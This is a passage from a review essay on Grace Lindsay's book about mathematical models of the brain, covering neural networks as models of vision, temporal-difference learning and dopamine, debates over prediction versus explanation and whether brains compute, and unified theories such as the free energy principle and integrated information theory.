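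Yamins and colleagues then built a four-layer network that recognised the test objects about as well as they could be identified from the neurons' responses. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation in those responses (the part that isn't random noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. To check whether the network did well simply because it could tell the categories apart, they compared it with a hypothetical model given every object's correct category. That model predicted the responses less well, so the network had captured more than the categories.

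Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 models with both monkey recordings and human brain scans. They checked whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in a model also do so in a brain, rather than predicting the activity of single neurons. They again found that models that performed better were more similar to the brain. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one method. It doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether predicting brain activity amounts to explaining it.

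The two fields' goals can also conflict. Lindsay notes that when a network outperforms people, engineers count it as a success, but neuroscientists have to count it as a mismatch between the model and the brain.

### Learning from reward

Hunter's summary of the chapter on reward begins with Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that came before food. Psychologists at first thought that repeated pairing might be enough for learning, but the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 made learning depend on errors in prediction. Starkweather and Uchida explain that an animal learns more about a signal only when an outcome violates an existing prediction. If a light already predicts food perfectly and a bell is then added, the animal learns little about the bell.

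The mathematician Richard Bellman was working in the 1950s on how to make a series of decisions when each affects the next. He defined the value of a situation recursively, as the reward that comes next plus the value of the situation after that. A planner who knows all the rewards and consequences can start at the end and work backwards. Animals rarely have this knowledge. In the 1980s Richard Sutton developed a method called temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values from experience. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out which actions to take from the rewards that follow. At each step it calculates a prediction error:

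δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value of a situation, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives and the trial ends. Let γ be 0.9, let the learner add half of each error, and start every value at 0. On the first trial, the step from light to tone produces no error. The juice produces an error of 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to tone produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the light gains a value of 0.225, although juice has never directly followed it. The juice now produces an error of only 0.5.

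After many trials, the tone is worth 1 and the light 0.9. The juice then causes no error, because 1 − 1 = 0. The light, which arrives without warning, now causes an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the juice doesn't arrive after the tone, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found the same pattern in monkeys while recording from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal and the neurons no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these neurons represents a temporal-difference error. The match is more persuasive because Sutton had not designed his equation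 to fit dopamine recordings.

Later experiments tested the equation more directly. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes one from 2020, in which mice moved towards a reward in virtual reality and the experimenters suddenly teleported them. A jump towards the reward raises V(next) above V(now), so δ should be positive, and a jump away should make δ negative. Dopamine signals briefly rose or fell as predicted.

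In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival theory in which animals look back from a reward to find which events usually came before it. According to the article in The Transmitter, this theory cannot reproduce the teleport result, and it needs arbitrary assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a more probable reward fails to come. The writer's own group ran the teleport experiment, so this judgement is informed but hardly neutral. The writer also concedes that simple versions of temporal-difference learning cannot explain all the dopamine data.

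Hunter's summary ends with a program for playing Atari video games, written by the London AI company DeepMind. The program combined temporal-difference learning with a convolutional network, which took the pixels on the screen as input and estimated the value of each joystick move. DeepMind trained the network's weights using prediction errors based on the game score. In results from 2015, the program reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It also stored past moments of play and learned from them again in random order. DeepMind described this technique as biologically inspired, because brains appear to replay recent experience during rest.

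David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, held that an explanation of a brain system must cover three levels: what the system is for, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, Marr thought that neuroscientists focused too much on circuits, and AI researchers too much on data structures and algorithms.

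Hunter reports that Lindsay thinks reward learning has come close to meeting Marr's demand. Few other topics in the book have a plausible answer at every level. The purpose of reward learning is to gain as much reward as possible over time, temporal-difference learning is a procedure for doing so, and dopamine neurons appear to supply the error that the procedure uses. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dopamine helps to change the connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper region whose activity reflects the values of choices.

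*Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) describes the theory as many people's "poster child" for Marr's levels, but finds open questions at each level. One difficulty is that the juice example assumes the learner already knows that the light and the tone are the situations that matter. An animal has to pick them out from everything else it sees and hears, and the equation does not include a way to do this.

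### What each field now takes from the other

AI researchers have continued to supply ideas about dopamine. Some of their programs learn the whole range of rewards that might follow an action instead of only the average, so they can distinguish a guaranteed drop of juice from an even chance of two drops or none. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, cites work from 2020 suggesting that dopamine neurons may do something similar. Neural networks are also still useful for studying vision. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, used them to predict how the cortex changes when monkeys learn new objects, which is a harder test than matching a trained brain. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, also from 2026, reports that a network optimised to predict its next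 visual input developed responses like those in several visual areas, with little tuning.

It is harder to say how much influence now runs in the other direction. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for investment in basic research that combines neuroscience and AI, because neuroscience had long driven progress in AI. David Sussillo, who signed it, is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. In October 2026, The Transmitter interviewed him about the history in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) and presented the two fields as having diverged. According to the interview's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

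In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra uses citations to study the connection between the fields. He finds that it is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscientists take mostly tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. An earlier essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that the two fields will continue to diverge.

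Two replies to Duarte in The Transmitter argue that neuroscience has had more influence than this suggests. One proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, because citations may miss them. The frog study supports this, since Selfridge's influence on it appears in a note of thanks, which a citation count would not include. The other reply emphasises the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience, and says many design choices in current AI tools parallel properties researchers attribute to the brain. The parallels are weaker evidence, because engineers can arrive at a brain-like design by working on the same problem. The number of neuroscience-inspired papers could also rise while their share of AI research shrinks, because the field is growing very fast.

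AI companies have practical reasons to stay interested in neuroscience. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* identifies energy efficiency and interpretability as two of their major concerns that overlap with the field. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, far less than the computers that run large AI models. Lindsay traces the problem of interpretability back to the first learning machines, and neuroscientists have long experience working out what the parts of a system do when nobody designed them. Some neuroscientists who move to industry work on other problems. One former New York University researcher in the article, who studied how brains choose between options such as what to have for dinner, now works on the networks that recommend content to Meta's users.

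## Disputes over brain-like networks, computation and unified theories

Neuroscientists adopted artificial networks as models largely because the networks predict brain activity, as convolutional networks did for macaque neurons in 2014, but they disagree about what that success shows. Some also deny that brains compute, and many doubt that one principle could explain a whole brain.

### Prediction and explanation

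Lindsay has defended networks as models of vision. In a commentary, Kietzmann, Lindsay and Kriegeskorte argue that an ideal model would account for both behaviour and the activity of neurons, in natural conditions as well as in laboratory experiments. Unlike a psychological theory stated in words, a network can recognise a chair, so an experimenter can give it any picture and compare its answer with a person's.

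Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers usually start from a false premise, that a model does what humans do if its output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. One pupil may know the answer to 6 × 7 by heart while another adds up six sevens, and both will say 42. It is safer to assume that a model that works like a person will match the data, but researchers can't then infer from a match how the model works.

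Guest and Martin also find a double standard in how researchers judge the claim that such networks work like brains. An engineer can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network now labels it a gibbon. Researchers usually blame the network's training or design and modify it, without giving up the claim. But a failure like this should count against the claim if a match counts in its favour.

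Scientists rarely prove things by deduction, though, and a match can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, its weight depends on how often networks that work differently from a brain would also match. If 90 per cent of brain-like networks would match and only 30 per cent of the others would, a match triples the odds that a network is brain-like. If 85 per cent of the others would match, the odds rise by only about 6 per cent.

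Many tests of prediction do seem to be this easy. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), hundreds of distinct models predict visual responses equally well. Part of the reason is how researchers fit the models, since even unsuitable features can imitate a neuron when enough units are combined. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits the number of units behind each prediction. In the primary visual cortex, a random network came closer to a trained one only when it could use hundreds of units to predict each neuron.

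Harder tests can reveal differences between the models. The Kempner researchers used each model to create series of images that should drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range. They then showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting neural responses differed in how well their images controlled the neurons' firing.

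Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes a related method in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Nearly every person and every model can identify a clearly written 3 or 7, so experimenters design an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. People's answers will then differ from those of at least one model. When Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020, the models that best predicted human judgements had learned what each digit looks like, and not only how to tell the digits apart, but even these models did not fully match people's answers.

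Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, trace the dispute to a change of goal in connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. They argue that before about 2010, connectionists built models to explore what followed from their theories, and did not take a good fit to data as proof that an explanation was true. In their view, prediction has since become a goal in itself. Hopfield's memory network fits the older tradition because he used it to show that a principle could work. Lindsay uses the newer kind of network but doesn't treat prediction as understanding.

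In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) responds to the complaint that a trained network merely replaces one black box with another by proposing that neuroscientists use such networks to test their methods. They have standard methods for interpreting recordings, but little evidence that these lead to correct explanations. In an artificial network, they can record every unit and change any connection. They could apply a method, form a hypothesis about how the network performs its task, and then alter the network to see whether the hypothesis holds. Lindsay thinks it helps that nobody knows the answer in advance, because someone who does may steer the analysis towards it.

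Work on networks has already cast doubt on a long-favoured method in neuroscience, which is to look for cells that respond strongly to a particular stimulus and assume that they matter most for processing it. In several studies that Lindsay cites, including one of her own, such selectivity mattered much less to a network's performance than expected, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording similarly tested standard methods on a simulated microprocessor running old video games, and learned little about how the chip worked. Lindsay prefers to test methods on networks because they share more basic properties with brains than a microprocessor does.

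Guest and Martin's objection is weak against this proposal because the proposal does not require a network to work as a brain does. The objection is stronger when researchers use the same networks to explain vision or attention. Lindsay also accepts that the tests might not produce any simple description of how a network works. Neuroscientists would then have to ask whether they could expect one for the brain.

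Some researchers call artificial networks "model organisms", a term biologists use for species such as mice and fruit flies. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, acknowledges that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, but argues that neuroscientists can learn from them by perturbing and changing them. One technique, brain-tuning, adjusts a language model so that its internal activity is closer to recordings of human brains. Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, replies in The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) that the label could distort funding and leaves out what shared evolutionary history can explain.

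Coutanche has a good point about ancestry. Mice and humans inherited many types of brain cell from a common ancestor, so a discovery in mice has some chance of holding for people even before anyone checks. With a network, researchers have to demonstrate each similarity. However, common descent doesn't guarantee that a finding will carry over, and Guest and Martin criticise careless inferences from monkeys to humans on the same grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that definitions of "model organism" vary, so the label settles little, and Lindsay's proposal works equally well without it.

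Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that foundation models will keep improving as they take in more brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A foundation model is a large network that learns from a broad body of data and that researchers can then adapt to many tasks. Stanford's next project is a "digital twin" of the human brain, which would learn from data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

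Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching film clips. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that the twin could predict responses to a wide range of new visual input, whereas earlier models could predict responses only to the type of stimulus in their training data. It could also infer anatomical features of individual neurons. These results are stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to familiar pictures, because a model that had only memorised patterns in the training films would probably fail both tests. Tolias values the twin mainly because scientists can run many more experiments on it than on an animal, then try the most promising ones in a real brain.

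In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. The body could matter a great deal, because the same command to a muscle moves an arm differently depending on the arm's starting position, and a model trained only on neural recordings does not simulate the arm.

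The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that these models partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks. This suggests that populations of neurons follow rules a machine can learn, though people may not be able to understand them. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* has begun to analyse the inner workings of the mouse model, much as Lindsay proposed for networks in general. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* defends much simpler models, and suggests that models of two or three neurons may be all that neuroscience needs, because a model as complicated as the brain would be as little use as a map as large as the country.

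Tiny models are easy to understand, but they are unlikely to be enough to explain vision because they cannot recognise a chair. The mouse twin would help if researchers could extract from it a short description of a circuit, and that description correctly predicted what happens when they silence particular cells in a living mouse. Better predictions of responses to new films would not be enough on their own.

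### Whether brains compute

McCulloch and Pitts, Marr and most of the other theorists in Lindsay's history treat the brain as something that processes information, a general view that philosophers call the computational theory of mind. *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Rescorla, 2015) explains that this was long the orthodox view in cognitive science but has since come under pressure from rivals. Its defenders have to say what "computes" means and show that the mind computes in that sense. They also have to explain how computational descriptions relate to descriptions of neurons and of what thoughts are about.

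On a broad definition, a system computes if its physical states follow a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and if a system made of something else could follow the same rule. The philosopher John Searle objected that this definition counts too many things as computing, because some pattern in the moving molecules of a wall probably matches the steps of a word processor. The usual reply is that a computer, unlike the wall, must also be set up to go through the right steps for other inputs.

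The fruit fly's compass supports the computational view. In a ring of neurons in the fly's brain, a single bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. As the fly turns, the bump moves round the ring by a roughly corresponding amount, even in the dark. If the fly turns 50 degrees right and then 20 left, the bump ends up about 30 degrees from its starting point, so the circuit has added up the turns. In 2017 researchers used light to create a bump at a new place on the ring, and it persisted there. The ring is an attractor network whose stable states form a continuous circle, unlike the separate memories in Hopfield's network. By treating the ring as an adder, researchers can correctly predict what it will do after a new series of turns, and the same description would fit a robot built from different parts.

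Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, opposes this way of thinking in his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*. He had made much of the case in earlier articles. He argues that a computer is a machine that someone can program, and that nobody programs a brain. He considers it a metaphor to say that evolution or experience does so. In his view, the metaphor seems to explain the mind only because words such as "memory" and "calculation" described minds before they described machines.

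Brette also criticises the idea of a neural code. Suppose a cell fires 40 spikes a second for a vertical bar and 20 for a tilted one, and that halving the contrast halves both rates. A rate of 20 could then mean a tilted bar at full contrast or a vertical bar at half contrast. An experimenter who holds the contrast fixed can read the angle from this cell, but the rest of the brain cannot, because contrast varies in ordinary vision. A defender can answer that the brain uses many cells at once. If a second cell fires 20 spikes a second for the vertical bar and 40 for the tilted one, the ratio between the two rates identifies the angle at any contrast.

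Brette also objects that a chain from stimulus to code to response gets the causes wrong, because an animal's movements change what it sees, which changes how it moves next. A larger population of cells does not answer this. The objection is a serious problem for experiments on passive animals, but less of one for the models of reward in Lindsay's book, in which every action can change the learner's next situation.

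Critics of the computational view often prefer to describe the brain as a dynamical system, whose parts continuously influence each other. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's example is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning arms rise and close a valve, which slows the engine and lowers the arms. Equations describe the governor exactly, though nothing in it calculates a correction step by step. But the fly's compass is also a dynamical system, so a system can fit both descriptions.

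In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a 2 December episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Luiz Pessoa, Xaq Pitkow and Luis Favela discuss whether neuroscientists should call brain activity "computation" at all. They come to the question from very different research backgrounds. Pitkow studies how neurons could carry out statistical inference. Pessoa has argued that mental functions arise from large, overlapping groups of brain regions. Favela, a philosopher, combines neuroscience with the study of how animals and their surroundings form a single system.

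Experiments cannot settle whether the brain computes while people mean different things by "compute". They can test particular claims, such as whether a pattern of activity still represents the same thing when the animal's situation changes, or whether altering the pattern has the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. The evidence on both points is good for the fly's compass but weaker for most of the human cortex. Lindsay's case for mathematics does not depend on whether the brain computes. Nobody thinks that a squid's nerve solves equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley's equations still predicted the speed of its spikes.

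### One principle for the whole brain

The book ends with a chapter on grand unified theories, a phrase from physics. Among the best-known candidates in neuroscience is the free energy principle, which Karl Friston of University College London proposed in the mid-2000s. In Friston's account, living things survive by avoiding sensory evidence that their own model of the world makes improbable. The improbability of the evidence, or surprise, is hard to calculate directly, so the brain reduces a quantity that can never be smaller than it:

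F = Σ q(cause) ln [q(cause) / P(cause and evidence)]

q is the brain's current degree of belief in each cause. Take the shaded disc that has a 90 per cent chance of being a bump and a 10 per cent chance of being a dent. The joint probabilities of the evidence with each cause are 0.45 for the bump and 0.05 for the dent. If q is 0.5 for each cause, F is 1.20. If q is 0.9 for the bump and 0.1 for the dent, the values given by Bayes' rule, F falls to 0.69, which equals the surprise. Changing beliefs cannot lower F further, but the animal can still change the evidence by acting. The Agora Collective's *What is Fundamental Intelligence?* identifies this extension to action as the radical part, because an agent then does what its model predicts it will do, instead of choosing actions for their rewards.

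Critics ask why an animal that minimises surprise would not sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston answers that an animal's model includes expectations of food and warmth, so the dark room would soon become very surprising. This answers the objection, but it makes the principle hard to test, since a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable expectation. Friston accepts that the principle itself cannot be proved false and compares it to general principles in physics, though particular models built on it can fail. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues reported that one such model had predicted how rat neurons in a dish reorganised as they learned to separate two mixed signals. That supports the model of those neurons, but another theory might have led to a similar model.

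The Thousand Brains theory covers only the neocortex. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, built it on Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 proposal that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that a human has about 150,000 columns. In his theory, each column learns models of whole objects by keeping track of where on an object its input comes from, and the columns then vote on what the object is. If one fingertip's input fits a mug or a bowl and another's fits a mug or a jar, the vote can settle on the mug. A 2000 experiment on ferrets gives the idea of a common circuit some support. Mriganka Sur's laboratory had rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in newborn animals, and cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles. But cortical areas differ in their layers and types of cell, and less than a fifth of the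 brain's neurons are in the cortex.

Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, in 2004. He starts from what he takes to be the essential properties of experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system determines about its own past and future beyond what its parts determine separately. Two on-off units that copy each other at every step illustrate a simplified version of the measure. Their joint state reveals both earlier states, which is two bits of information, but each unit alone reveals nothing about its own past, so Φ is 2. If each unit copies only itself, the parts account for everything and Φ is 0. A network whose signals travel only forwards also has a Φ of 0, even if it recognises pictures well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed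 out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many people regard as a reason to reject the theory.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test in *Nature* of the theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. The rival holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes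 inside the skull.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would keep representing an image, and stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the image was visible. Activity there lasted as long as the image, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation. This is a serious failure because the theory ties consciousness to the connections within this region. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain both when an image appeared and when it vanished. The researchers mostly failed to find the second burst, and the front of the brain carried only some of the information about what people saw.

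The experiment did not measure Φ, which nobody can calculate for a human brain, so the successful prediction about duration supports integrated information theory only indirectly. Other theories also give reason to expect lasting activity in visual areas. In 2023, after the consortium presented early results, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. That label seems too strong for a theory whose supporters agreed to a public test and saw one of its predictions fail. The letter's complaint that the theory's core remains untested is harder to answer.

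According to Hunter's review for the IMA, Lindsay raises a more general doubt near the end of the book, asking whether the brain, as the product of long evolution, is too complex to be understood as a whole. Evolution adds new parts to old ones and keeps whatever works well enough, so scientists cannot assume that one simple law covers memory, vision and movement. Hawkins's reply is that the human neocortex expanded quickly in evolutionary terms, and copying one successful circuit many times would be a fast way to expand it. Friston's reply is that his principle applies to anything that survives, so evolution's products must obey it however untidy they are. But a principle that general gives little detail about how the brain works, just as natural selection applies to all living things and biologists still had to find out separately how a kidney works.

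The reader who reviewed the book on Goodreads in May 2021 complained that Lindsay "appears to timidly hitch her wagon" to Friston's theories, which in the reader's view offer no clear path to useful results. This is hard to reconcile with her 2022 paper, where she warned that complex systems like the brain are "easy to find stories in" and that a satisfying story may be false. Zimmerman found a similar warning against beautiful theories in the book. Neither warning mentions Friston, so she could still have some sympathy for his ideas, but one would not expect such warnings from a committed supporter.

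Hunter also observes that Lindsay briefly describes some controversial theories of consciousness and suggests how unsatisfactory they are. He thinks the book shows that neuroscientists have explained many measurable properties of the brain without such a theory. In 2023, Lindsay co-authored a report, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, that drew on several scientific theories of consciousness to list its possible indicators in AI systems.

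Clegg objected to the chapter because it felt too much like an overview and brought in consciousness, which needs whole books of its own. He would have preferred an ending that pulled the earlier topics together and looked ahead to future developments.
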